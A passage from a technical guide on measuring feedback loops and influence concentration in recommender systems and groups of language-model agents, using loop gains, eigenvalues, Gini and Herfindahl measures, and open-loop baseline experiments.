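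The graph has two loops, and the gain of each is the product of its weights. The loop through the recommender has a gain of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the loop through memory has a gain of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

If something raises users' interest in a topic by 1, the topic's level rises by 0.8 in the recommender and 0.3 in memory one step later. After another step, 0.72 returns to users' interest through the recommender and 0.06 through memory, for a total of 0.78. Each round trip takes two steps, so after ten steps 0.78⁵, or about 0.29, of the original increase is left.

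The largest eigenvalue expresses this as a rate per step. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one step multiplies a change whose proportions across the nodes stay the same. In this graph, that happens when the recommender changes by about 0.91 and memory by about 0.34 for every 1 in users. Each step then multiplies all three changes by √0.78, or about 0.88. The rise that began with users alone moves back and forth between nodes and shrinks to about 0.88 of its previous size per step on average. Changes eventually fade if the largest eigenvalue is below 1 in size and can grow if it is above 1.

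To find the dominant loop, the operator sets one weight in a loop to zero and recalculates the eigenvalue. The last column shows the level at which users' interest settles if something outside the system adds 1 to it at every step.

| Graph | Left after two steps | Largest eigenvalue | Effect of a steady push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loops | 0.78 | 0.88 | 4.5 |
| Recommender loop cut | 0.06 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
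| Memory loop cut | 0.72 | 0.85 | 3.6 |

Cutting the recommender loop lowers the eigenvalue far more than cutting the memory loop does, so the recommender loop dominates. The memory loop still matters because it raises the effect of a steady push from 3.6 to 4.5. If the recommender loop had a gain of 0.95, the memory loop would bring the total to 1.01, and changes would grow instead of fading. Cutting either loop would then stop the growth.

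The example also shows why total influence makes a poor weight. A steady push of 1 on the recommender eventually raises users' interest by 0.9/0.22, or about 4.1. An operator who used 4.1 as the arrow's weight would calculate a loop gain of 3.3 instead of the real gain of 0.72.

Comparing loops of different lengths also requires converting each loop's gain to a factor per step. A gain of 0.72 is a factor of 0.85 per step over two steps but 0.95 per step over six, so the longer loop's effects last longer. Large graphs also have too many loops to check one by one. Ten agents that all receive each other's outputs form 1,112,073 loops, counting only loops that pass through each agent at most once.

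Engineers and management scientists in system dynamics have worked on finding the dominant loop for decades. *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter* (Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein, 2019) traces one approach to Forrester, who in 1982 measured how strongly an eigenvalue responds to a small change in a loop's gain. In the three-node example, a 1 per cent increase in the recommender loop's gain raises the eigenvalue by 0.46 per cent, and the same increase in the memory loop's gain raises it by 0.04 per cent. Later researchers reduced the number of loops to check by finding a smaller, independent set that produces all of a model's behaviour.

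### Whose starting belief counts

The eigenvalue test is less useful for agents that average each other's beliefs under the DeGroot rule, because the largest eigenvalue is then always 1. The graph can still show each agent's social power, which is its share of influence over the group's final belief.

Suppose three agents each give a hub a weight of 0.7 and themselves 0.3, while the hub gives itself 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. An agent's long-run influence share is the sum, over everyone who listens to it, of the listener's own share times the weight the listener gives it:

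- Hub: 0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × (0.1 × 0.7) = 0.7
- Each other agent: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.1

The shares are therefore 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the hub starts out wrong by 10 and the others are right, the group ends up wrong by 7.

The effective number of sources is the number of equally influential sources that would be as concentrated as the actual ones. It is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

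1/(0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 1/0.52 ≈ 1.92

The Gini coefficient of the same shares is 0.45. If the agents start with independent and equally reliable estimates, the expected squared error of the group's answer is one agent's expected squared error divided by the effective number of agents, so four agents with these weights are about as accurate as an equal-weight average of two.

Batra and colleagues use a similar name, effective independent voters, for a different quantity, which they calculate from how often agents are right or wrong together. If r is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents count as 3/(1 + 2r) voters. After twelve rounds of debate, the figure was 1.02 to 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone.

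This shows that the debaters' final answers were almost copies of one another, but not that debate wasted information. Three agents that pooled their evidence perfectly would also give identical answers and count as one voter, although each would have an influence share of a third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 percentage points more common after debate than after the agents reconsidered alone, which is better evidence of harm. Debate improved on a simple vote over the agents' first answers by at most about one point.

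### Exposure and realised influence

The weights in the hub example measure realised influence, which is how much each source changed a reader. Operators more often know exposure, which is what a reader could have seen. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for converting exposure into realised influence.

They start from a log of messages, give old messages less weight, and calculate what fraction of each reader's exposure came from each source. They multiply this fraction by the source's prominence, which is high if many agents hear from the source, especially if those agents are prominent themselves. The result is the source's score, s. The source's realised influence on that reader is

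s^(1/τ) divided by the sum of s^(1/τ) over all the reader's sources

The larger the attention width, τ, the more evenly the reader divides its attention. If three sources have scores in the ratio 5:3:2, a width of 1 gives them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the influence. A width of 0.3 gives them 81, 15 and 4 per cent, and a width of 10 gives them 35, 33 and 32 per cent.

The paper's herding theorem applies when one agent, the hub, is the highest-scoring source for every other agent and has a single highest-scoring source of its own. As attention narrows, every other agent copies the hub, while the hub and its top source copy each other. Below a certain attention width, the effective number of sources is at most 8, however many agents the group contains. That width depends on how many sources an agent has. If each agent's top source scores twice as high as the next one, the width must be below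 about 0.24 when agents have up to 10 sources, and below about 0.13 when they have up to 100.

Even with very wide attention and mutual exposure, all starting beliefs count equally only if every agent has the same number of sources. In a star of ten agents, for example, the hub hears everyone, while each of the other nine hears only the hub and itself. With very wide attention, the hub still has five times as much influence as any other agent, so the effective number of sources is 5.8.

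Liu and colleagues' equalising rule corrects this by giving each source a divisor, which starts at 1. Each reader divides each source's weight by that source's divisor, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After each round, the software multiplies each divisor by the total attention its source received. In the four-agent example, the hub receives 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 and each of the others receives 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so these become the divisors. The other agents' weights of 0.7 for the hub and 0.3 for themselves become 0.25 and 0.75, and the hub's weights all become 0.25. Every agent now receives a total attention of 1, so the influence shares are equal and the effective number of sources is 4. One update is enough here, but most graphs need several.

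The researchers tested the formula and the rule with groups of small language models, mostly Qwen2.5-7B:

- In HiddenBench, each of 24 agents had a different clue to a problem, and the hub was confidently wrong. Widening attention raised the group's accuracy by 64 percentage points. With attention kept narrow, updating prices once a round raised it from 10 to 61 per cent over the discussion.
- In Werewolf, a game in which 16 agents try to identify a hidden opponent, the opponent was the hub. Widening attention raised accuracy by 61 points. The prices raised it from only 5 to 18 per cent, compared with 24 per cent when the researchers balanced influence fully in every round.
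- In AgentsNet, agents had to choose colours that differed from their neighbours'. Groups with stronger models at the centre had fewer conflicts than groups with those models at the edge, by 1.5 with 8 agents and 10.6 with 50.

The first two results show that a badly placed source can mislead a group. When Liu and colleagues removed that source, the collapse disappeared. But the results do not show that language models naturally pay such narrow attention, because the software set the attention width. It calculated the weights and passed each agent only the messages from its most influential sources. An operator would need perturbation tests to find out how a model divides its attention among the messages it receives.

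The equalising rule is best when all agents are equally reliable. If the hub is an expert, equal shares underuse its knowledge, and AgentsNet shows that a group can benefit from having capable agents at its centre. The proof also assumes that who reads whom does not depend on how wrong each agent is. That assumption fails if confident mistakes attract more readers, or if a platform promotes posts according to what they claim.

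### Where the graph misleads

A route missing from the graph can make an unstable system look stable. In the three-node example, suppose users also have habits, so that 0.3 of any change in their interest carries over to the next step by itself. The largest eigenvalue is then about 1.05 instead of 0.88, so changes grow. Cutting the memory loop would lower it only to 1.01. The missing route can also run through another company's system, like the hidden loops that Sculley and colleagues described, and the operator may have no data on it.

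Giving a connection a single weight also assumes that doubling a change in the input doubles its effect. On a ranked list, five extra plays may leave a song in second place, while ten may move it to first. In the naming game described earlier, the fitted rule for the largest Gemma 4 model implies that when the agent's memory is evenly split, a one-point shift in it moves the model's output by about 2.7 points. When the memory is almost unanimous, the same shift has little effect.

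Influences are not always additive either. Batra and colleagues showed agents only the other agents' answers, only their reasoning, or both. With Qwen3.5-9B, the separate effects of answers and reasoning added up to the combined effect. The combined effect was larger than the sum with Llama 3.1 8B and smaller with Gemma 4 E4B.

Schoenberg and colleagues' own method, Loops That Matter, handles sudden jumps better because it doesn't need smooth equations. For each step of a simulation, it calculates how much of a node's change came from each incoming arrow. If users' clicks rise by 100, and 80 of these come from the recommender, the arrow from the recommender to clicks scores 0.8. The method then multiplies the scores around each loop. A loop, or a set of loops, is dominant over a period if it accounts for at least half of the change. A loop in which nothing is changing scores zero, however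 high its gain. *The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure* (2020) also notes that gain alone does not capture a loop's effect on the elements in it. Because the method needs a simulation, the operator has to model the platform first, and any route missing from the influence graph will be missing from the model too.

Weights also change over time. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, by drawing a separate graph of comments and replies for each day. These graphs are closer to exposure than to realised influence, because a reply shows that one agent responded to another, not that it changed its mind. The most influential agents in the graphs varied from day to day. If ten agents each held nearly all the influence for a different day, a single graph of all ten days would show equal shares. Daily graphs would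 show which agent dominated each day, but each graph would contain less data, so its weights would be less certain.

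## How to measure concentration of influence

An influence graph gives each source a share of the total influence. To track those shares over time, an operator has to summarize them in one or two numbers. The choice of measure matters because common measures can rank two groups in opposite orders of concentration. The choice of what to count also matters, because posts, attention and influence can be distributed very differently on the same platform.

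### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient compares every member of a group with every other member. For n sources with shares p₁ to pₙ that add up to 1, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| / 2n

The hub and its three neighbours in the last section had influence shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The hub's share differs from each neighbour's by 0.6, and the neighbours' shares are equal. The double sum counts every pair twice, so it comes to 2 × 3 × 0.6 = 3.6, and dividing by 8 gives 0.45.

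If the hub held everything, the result would be 0.75. The maximum is (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 only in a large group. Some researchers divide by 2(n − 1) instead, so the maximum is always 1. *A Scalable Formula for the Moments of a Family of Self-Normalized Statistics* (De la Peña, Yao and Zou, 2025) uses this version, which gives 0.60 for the hub example. The two versions give very different results in small groups. When an agent divides its preference 60–20–20 between three people, Li and colleagues get a coefficient of 0.267, while the other version gives 0.40.

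Now suppose the operator adds four agents that nobody listens to. The first four agents have exactly the same influence as before, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.45 to 0.725. The effective number of sources stays at 1.92. In general, if adding members with nothing increases a group from n to m, the coefficient becomes

1 − (n/m)(1 − G)

Both values are correct. The first measures inequality among the agents with some influence, and the second measures it among all agents present.

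The choice of population can affect a measure of concentration more than any other choice. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna et al., 2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.601 for posting on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The researchers could observe only the 15,083 accounts that had posted or commented, while the platform reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups. Counting every sign-up as a member would raise the coefficient for the same posts above 0.99. Many of those sign-ups may never have been working agents, so the larger population isn't obviously the right one. An operator should choose a population before calculating anything and use it throughout.

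### Top-k share, Herfindahl index and entropy

The top-k share is the fraction of total influence that the k largest sources hold. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squared shares, and one divided by it is the effective number of sources. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each source's share, and it is highest when all shares are equal. With natural logarithms, e raised to the entropy is another measure of the effective number of sources.

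| Shares | Gini | Top one | Top two | Herfindahl | Effective number (Herfindahl) | Effective number (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 70% | 80% | 0.52 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| The same, plus four zeros | 0.725 | 70% | 80% | 0.52 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| 0.475, 0.475, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.45 | 47.5% | 95% | 0.45 | 2.21 | 2.44 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 70% | 90% | 0.54 | 1.85 | 2.23 |

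The first and third groups have the same Gini coefficient, but other measures rank them differently. The group with one dominant source is more concentrated by the Herfindahl index and the top-one share, while the group in which two sources hold nearly all the influence is more concentrated by entropy and the top-two share. The Herfindahl index or the top-one share is therefore better for an operator who fears that one source will take over.

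Squaring makes the Herfindahl index depend mostly on the largest sources. The hub alone contributes 0.49 of the 0.52. Suppose one source has 70 per cent of the influence and thirty others have 1 per cent each, then 27 of the small ones disappear, leaving three with 10 per cent each. The effective number based on the Herfindahl index falls only from 2.03 to 1.92, while the entropy version falls from 5.1 to 2.6. Entropy is therefore better for detecting losses like those in the restaurant simulations, which mostly affected venues with few customers. However, a short record misses many rare sources, which makes entropy look too low.

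The top-k share is the easiest to explain, but it can miss large changes. If the hub's three neighbours went from 10 per cent each to 30, 0 and 0, the top-one share would still be 70 per cent. If the top group is defined as a percentage of agents instead of a fixed number, its share also depends on how many agents are counted. The top quarter of the four agents is one agent with 70 per cent of the influence, but after the operator adds the four agents with zero influence, it is two agents with 80 per cent.

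The last row of the table shows what happens if two of the hub's neighbours belong to the same company and are counted as one source. The Herfindahl index rises, as it should, because fewer parties share control. But the Gini coefficient falls, because the group has one fewer small member.

### Seven measures on Twitter

*Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022) compares seven inequality measures on data from Twitter, where most of the researchers worked. For more than 100 million authors who posted in August 2021, the researchers counted how often readers saw, liked, shared or replied to each author's tweets. A tweet counted as seen, called an impression, if at least half of it was on screen for half a second. Authors who got no response stayed in the data with a count of zero.

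The Gini coefficient was above 0.95 for every type of response, so close to the maximum that it was hard to tell one distribution from another. The share going to the top 1 per cent of authors varied more. In a summary with the same title, Lazovich (2022) reports that they received almost 80 per cent of impressions and almost 90 per cent of quote tweets, in which a reader shares a tweet and adds a comment. Ratios between the top and bottom fifths could be calculated only for impressions, because the bottom fifth received none of the other responses and the ratio would have meant dividing by zero.

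Lazovich and colleagues rated each measure on eight criteria, such as stability and ease of interpretation. The top percentage share did best, failing only one criterion because the figure for a whole platform can't be calculated from the figures for its subgroups. They rated the Gini coefficient low on ease of interpretation because a change of 0.02 has no everyday meaning.

These ratings don't transfer well to small groups of agents. The measures were stable partly because the data covered 100 million people. In a group of 22 agents, the top 1 per cent is less than one agent, so the share of the top one or top four agents makes more sense. The comparison also left out the Herfindahl index, perhaps because an effective number of sources is less useful when there are millions of sources.

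### Exposure, influence, work and feedback

People who talk about concentration in an AI system may have any of four quantities in mind:

| Quantity | Who or what holds the shares | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Items, such as songs or posts | Logs of what people or agents saw |
| Influence | Sources, such as authors or agents | Tests of how much each source changes others |
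| Work | Agents | Counts of messages, posts or steps |
| Feedback | Loops | The gain of each loop |

High concentration on one measure does not imply high concentration on another. If ten articles each have 100 readers, exposure is equal across articles, but one author may have written nine of them. If the hub and its neighbours all wrote the same number of messages, the Gini coefficient would be 0 for work and 0.45 for influence.

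Loops also need a measure of total strength, because each loop's share of the combined gain doesn't determine how quickly a change fades. In the three-node example, the recommender loop holds 92 per cent of the combined gain of 0.78. If both gains were a tenth as large, it would still hold 92 per cent, but any change would fade almost at once. If each loop had a gain of 0.5, their shares would be equal, but a change would never fade because the combined gain would be 1.

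On real platforms, attention is usually more concentrated than work. Researchers have measured both on Moltbook:

| Study | What it counted | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Price and colleagues | Posts | 0.601 |
| Price and colleagues | Upvotes | 0.992 |
| *Form Without Function* | Posts | 0.779 |
| *Form Without Function* | Karma | 0.935 |
| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* | Activity | 0.839 |

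Price and colleagues and *Form Without Function* (2026) both report that attention was more concentrated than posts, but their figures for posts differ widely. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) gives a third figure, for activity in general. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the inequality came more from who received attention than from how heavily agents used each connection. None of these figures measures influence, and the differences between them don't establish a trend, because studies like these can differ in dates, populations and definitions.

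*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* examined the accounts that participants followed. The Gini coefficient was 0.72 for the tweets those accounts published and 0.83 for the tweets participants saw. Both figures have wide intervals (0.56 to 0.87 and 0.59 to 0.99), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Work and reward can also come apart. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Incentive Pathologies in a Live LLM Agent Arena*, studied a platform on which 22 AI agents add reasoning steps, called nodes, to shared problems and earn credits for them. The first author created the platform and runs it. The Gini coefficient was about 0.58 for the agents' scores and 0.745 for the number of nodes they wrote. Four of the agents show how little one says about the other:

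| Agent | Score | Nodes | Score per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| traeglm | 20,141 | 33,952 | 0.6 |
| agentglm | 18,907 | 2,928 | 6.5 |
| qwenwork | 7,782 | 8 | 973 |
| mulerun_sa_v3 | 178 | 3,533 | 0.05 |

The agent mulerun_sa_v3 has more nodes than agentglm but only about a hundredth of its score. An agent's score is what it has earned after taxes, refunds and bonuses, so it doesn't measure influence either. Lei and Lei think this redistribution is why scores were less concentrated than nodes.

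### Comparing groups of different sizes

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) gave groups of 8 to 512 language-model agents coding, planning and reasoning tasks, with more work for larger groups. They counted each agent's claims, meaning its proposals, revisions, criticisms and summaries. The last column below is the paper's effective number per agent multiplied by group size.

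| Agents | Gini | Effective number per agent | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 7 |
| 32 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 26 |
| 128 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 93 |
| 512 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 328 |

Agents shared the work less equally as groups grew, but the effective number of contributors also rose, from 7 to 328. By that second measure, an operator worried about depending on a handful of agents would find the largest group the safest. Venkatesh and Cui call the most active agents an intellectual elite whose influence grows with scale. But their counts measure work, not influence, because an agent can write many claims that nobody uses.

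Another of their columns, headed "Top-1", gives 4 per cent for groups of eight. This can't be the leading agent's share, which must be at least 12.5 per cent in a group that size, so the column probably means the top 1 per cent of agents. Even then, if five of 512 agents did 11 per cent of the work, the effective number from the Herfindahl index could be at most about 250. The figure of 328 may therefore come from another formula or from averaging over different runs.

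The Gini coefficient has a lower maximum in small groups, but this explains little of its rise with group size. Correcting for it by dividing by n − 1 instead of n raises the coefficient for eight agents from 0.20 to 0.23 and leaves it at 0.39 for 512. Chance differences between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.02, are also too small to explain the rise.

A subtler bias appears when a few members are vastly larger than the rest. Most small samples contain none of them, so they look too equal. Taleb (2015), in *How to (Not) Estimate Gini Coefficients for Fat Tailed Variables*, simulated wealth with a true Gini coefficient of 0.83. The average coefficient was 0.71 for populations of 1,000 people, 0.75 for 10,000 and 0.80 for ten million. Merging ten identical countries of 1,000 people would seem to increase inequality, even though nobody's wealth had changed. De la Peña and colleagues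 calculated the bias exactly for samples as small as three and found that it grows as samples shrink and extreme values become more common. There is no bias for the gamma distribution, which has fewer extreme values.

*Gini estimation under infinite variance* (2017) recommends fitting a curve to the extreme values and calculating the Gini coefficient from the curve, which needs far less data. The method's accuracy depends on how well the assumed curve fits, and limits on context and running time may stop agents from reaching the extremes it predicts. A simpler check is to draw many random groups of eight from the 512-agent runs and average their coefficients. If the average is near 0.20, group size alone could explain the rise. If it is near 0.39, work really was less equal in the larger groups.

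### Short records and wide intervals

Too few events bias the Gini coefficient upward. Suppose 1,000 equally popular songs get 1,000 plays at random. About 37 per cent of the songs get none, and the coefficient is 0.52. With an average of 10 plays per song it is 0.18, and with 100 it is 0.06. A quiet week can therefore look more concentrated than a busy one when only the number of plays has changed.

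The remedy is to compare equal amounts of data. Hashemi and colleagues did this when measuring unpredictability by splitting their independent world into halves, each the same size as an influence world.

The same effect may explain part of a result from Twitter. Lazovich and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of authors got around 77 per cent of impressions on tweets from accounts that readers followed, but close to 99 per cent on certain recommendations from accounts they did not follow. They suggest that these recommendations spread through the social network, so each new follower also lets an author reach that follower's own followers. But authors generally got fewer impressions from these recommendations. When fewer impressions are spread over the same number of authors, more authors get none, however the algorithm ranks them.

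For a small group, an interval shows how much the result depends on a few members. To bootstrap theirs, Lei and Lei drew 22 agents at random from the 22 in the arena, allowing repeats, calculated the Gini coefficient, and did this 10,000 times. Any given agent, including the leader, is missing from about 36 per cent of the draws. The 95 per cent interval was 0.41 to 0.72 for scores and 0.57 to 0.84 for nodes. Lei and Lei had predicted a score coefficient above 0.7, and they rightly call the result inconclusive. After a public disclosure about certain agents, treating them as one entity raised the score coefficient from 0.577 to 0.625.

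The 22 agents were the arena's whole population, so the measured concentration of their scores that day has no sampling error. The bootstrap interval is useful for predicting how concentrated the scores of another 22 agents would be under the same rules. It may be too narrow, because bootstrapping treats the agents as independent, but these agents built on each other's work.

### The leader and the trend

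The top four agents in the arena held 97.2 per cent of the total score on 19 October, before the platform changed its taxes and rewards, and 49.4 per cent on 25 October. The Gini coefficient of scores was 0.582, 0.579 and 0.577 on three dates between 22 and 25 October, so someone who saw only those figures would conclude that concentration was stable.

Lei and Lei give no Gini coefficient for 19 October, but its minimum can be calculated from the top-four share. If a fraction f of the members holds a share s of the total, the coefficient is at least s − f. Four of the 22 agents held 97.2 per cent that day, so the coefficient was at least 0.972 − 4/22, or 0.79. It had therefore fallen by at least 0.2 before the first of the three measurements. Lei and Lei also contrast the fall in the top-four share with the top-ten share, which stayed at 92 to 93 per cent after the changes. They have no earlier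 top-ten figure, but the top ten include the top four, so the top-ten share must have been at least 97.2 per cent on 19 October, which means it fell too.

These measures don't show who the leader is, just as they don't show which songs became hits in the Music Lab experiments, and who counts as the leader can depend on the definition. When Price and colleagues ranked Moltbook's agents by number of connections and by how often they lay on the shortest path between two others, only four agents appeared in both top tens.

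An operator should record the names of the top few sources in each period and how many of them were also at the top in the previous period. Suppose that each week one agent has 70 per cent of the influence in a group. If the leading agent changes with the task, the group may simply be following the agent with the most relevant knowledge. If the same agent leads whatever the task, its past influence may be keeping it in the lead.

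## How to test whether a loop is causing the concentration

An agent may have the most influence in its group every week because of its past influence or because it gives better answers, and its share of influence looks the same in either case. An operator can distinguish the two causes by comparing the working system with an open-loop baseline, in which outputs don't feed back into later inputs.

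### The procedure

For the music app that ranks songs by past plays, the probe has six steps:

1. State the suspected loop. Here, plays raise a song's place in the list, and a higher place brings more plays. The operator also writes down how long a round trip takes (a week) and which result would count against the suspicion.
2. Record where inputs came from. For each play, the log should show how the listener found the song (the list, a search or an outside link), where it stood in the list and which version of the ranking was running.
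3. Run an open-loop baseline with the same songs and a similar audience, but with the list in random order.
4. Run several closed-loop copies. All start from the same state, but each learns only from its own listeners.
5. Perturb one output and trace it. The operator adds 40 plays to one song in half of the copies and follows the difference from week to week.
6. Compare concentration, divergence and gain over time, in the copies and in the baseline.

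The log should also record what the system displayed separately from what people did with it. *CoSimRec* (2026), which traces coordinated content through a simulated recommender, treats exposure as the stronger measure because it comes directly from the recommendation lists, while simulated clicks also depend on the researchers' assumptions about user behavior.

The baseline should cut only the suspected return path. In the restaurant simulations, the baseline recommender was trained only once, which cut the loop but also deprived the model of new data. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, avoided this problem with a baseline that kept learning from ratings of randomly chosen items, while the closed-loop models learned from ratings of items they had recommended. A real platform can rarely show random items to everyone, but it can show them to a small group of users.

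Step five needs many copies because plays vary by chance. If a song gets about 1,000 plays a week, two identical copies will typically differ by about 45. An effect of 32 plays would be hard to detect with a single pair, but averaging over 20 pairs reduces the chance difference to about 10. In a simulation, the operator can remove much of this noise by giving both copies the same random numbers.

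### Five songs in two copies

Suppose the baseline and two closed-loop copies end with these shares of plays:

| Song | Open loop | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| D | 15% | 6% | 6% |
| E | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Divergence from open loop | 0 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

The rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.20 to 0.50 suggests that the loop concentrates plays. The coefficient can't show whether the winner is arbitrary, because it is the same in both copies. An operator who ran only the first copy would see the audience's favourite win and might conclude that the loop merely exaggerates quality, but in the second copy C wins. Half of all plays would have to move to other songs to turn one copy into the other. A second open-loop run would show how much of that difference chance alone could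 produce.

The operator should calculate the Gini coefficient for each copy, then average the coefficients. Averaging the shares first gives 35, 20, 35, 6 and 4 per cent, with a coefficient of only 0.36, because it evens out the two winners' shares. Even a correct average doesn't show whether the same items won each time. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran each of their simulations five times and tracked the average Gini coefficient and other measures after every retraining. To test for arbitrary winners, they would also have had to compare the five runs with each other.

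If two copies have clearly different leaders, the leader isn't fixed. Two copies with the same leader are only weak evidence that it is fixed. Even if all eight copies in a test have the same leader, the chance that it also leads a ninth could plausibly be as low as 69 per cent.

The two comparisons together can give several results:

| Concentration, compared with open loop | Leaders of the copies | Likely explanation |
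|---|---|---|
| Higher | Same as in the baseline | The loop enlarges an existing lead |
| Higher | The same in every copy, but not the baseline's | The loop consistently favours something other than taste, such as an early release date |
| Higher | Different in each copy | Early chance events decide who wins |
| About the same | Different in each copy | The loop changes who wins, but not by how much |
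| About the same | Same as in the baseline | The loop has little effect, or the test was too short |

Hashemi and colleagues found a result close to the fourth row when they repeated the Music Lab experiment with language models. With song counts visible but the list in random order, GPT-5 nano was the only one of the 13 models whose Gini coefficient did not rise above its baseline, but its choices still diverged significantly from those it made without counts. Across all the models, ordering the list by popularity significantly increased divergence and the differences between worlds, but not the Gini coefficient. A probe that measured only concentration would have missed both effects.

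### Estimating the gain from successive models

An operator who has kept old versions of a model may be able to estimate the loop gain without an experiment. In the one-line model, each new prediction is f(t+1) = s + βf(t), where s is the stable signal and β the gain. Subtracting one round from the next removes s:

f(t+2) − f(t+1) = β[f(t+1) − f(t)]

If three successive models predict 0, 0.2 and 0.36 for an item, the changes are 0.2 and 0.16, so the gain is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. The stable signal is 0.2, and the predictions will settle at 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1. Hardt points out that the operator could therefore stop after two rounds of retraining and go directly to the settled prediction.

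If the operator trains with a penalty δ on large predictions, the feedback strength is the ratio multiplied by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the same three predictions imply a feedback strength of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The predictions settle only because of the penalty, and would grow without limit if it were removed.

For many items at once, Hardt's formula multiplies each item's second change by its first, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared first changes. If the items have different gains, the result is a weighted average of those gains. For the two songs with gains of 0.8 and 0.9, the first two changes give 0.86. Dividing each song's second change by its first recovers both gains.

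The estimate fails when the environment changes. Suppose the stable signal rises from 0.2 to 0.24 before the third model because a film uses the song. The third prediction is 0.24 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the ratio is 0.2/0.2 = 1, which wrongly suggests that changes never fade. If the signal instead falls to 0.16, the ratio is 0.6, below the true gain of 0.8. The ratio can also indicate a loop where none exists. A song whose popularity outside the app grows from 0 to 0.2 and then 0.36 produces the same three predictions as a loop with a gain of 0.8.

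A perturbation test avoids this problem. Suppose one copy starts with a prediction of 0 and another with 0.5, and the film affects both equally. The first prediction rises to 0.2 and then 0.4, and the second to 0.6 and then 0.72. The gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.32, a factor of 0.8 each time. This factor is the correct gain because the film's effect cancels out when we subtract one prediction from the other.

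Hardt's result also assumes unlimited data. If each of the three predictions has a typical random error of 0.02, the estimated gain has a typical error of about 0.22. An operator who calculated 0.8 from such data couldn't be confident that the true gain was below 1.

### Control groups that share data

On a live platform, the copies have to be groups of users at the same moment in time, and data can leak between them. Suppose half of an app's users see songs in random order and half see them ranked by plays, but the ranking counts plays from both groups. A song would get 100 plays a week without the loop, and the loop has a gain of 0.9, so ranking for everyone would raise it to 1,000. In the test, the loop is weaker because half of the users whose plays are counted don't see the ranking. The ranked group's plays, scaled up to the full audience, settle at about 264 a week. The measured multiplier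 would therefore be 2.6, when the true one is 10.

In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the term "symbiosis bias" for the error that arises when the algorithms in an A/B test share training data. They recommend keeping the feedback loop within each algorithm, since that is part of what the test should measure, and suppressing the loop between the two algorithms.

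They also found signs of the bias on a recommender with millions of users. The platform assigned whole countries either to its usual algorithm or to one that promoted recent content. Countries with the usual algorithm engaged more with the promoted content if their past viewing had overlapped more with that of the other group. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis is not fully rigorous, because it relies partly on before-and-after comparisons.

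Operators can limit the leak in several ways, each with a cost:

- Train each algorithm only on its own group's data. This matches step four of the probe, but each algorithm then has less data, and some suffer from this more than others. Using two equal groups and leaving everyone else out of the comparison helps.
- Assign clusters of similar users together. Most of the data that matters to a user then comes from the same group, but only if the clusters are good.
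- Divide the items as well as the users. This blocks more of the leak but gives each algorithm a smaller catalogue.
- Switch everyone back and forth between algorithms. Nobody then shares data at the same moment, but plays from one period affect the next.
- Keep the pooled data but weight each record by the probability that it came from each group, as *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes. Brennan and colleagues note that these probabilities may be hard to estimate.

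Shared data can make the worse algorithm look better. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) analyses an algorithm that always picks the item with the best average result so far. On its own, this algorithm may settle permanently on an inferior item if a better one gives poor early results. When it is tested beside an algorithm that sometimes tries other items, it learns from those trials without having to run them itself, so it gets the higher score. An operator who trusted that score would adopt an algorithm that can make early leads permanent. The test still picks the better algorithm if the worse one's fault is that it experiments too much.

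Li and colleagues suggest a check that fits how companies usually introduce changes. The operator gradually gives more users the algorithm that seemed better in testing. If average results across the whole platform get worse, the test probably picked the wrong algorithm.

### When there is no clean baseline

Outside researchers can't switch off a platform's ranking, and the system may already have influenced all of an operator's users. Other methods have weaker requirements, but each answers a narrower question.

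Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to remove a recommender's effect from a single table of users' ratings. They need no dates and no record of what the system recommended. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks the table down into patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like war films. The researchers assume that the recommender repeatedly suggests items similar to those a user has already rated. After some rescaling, a pattern with a true strength of σ then appears in the table with a strength of

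σ/(1 − ασ²)

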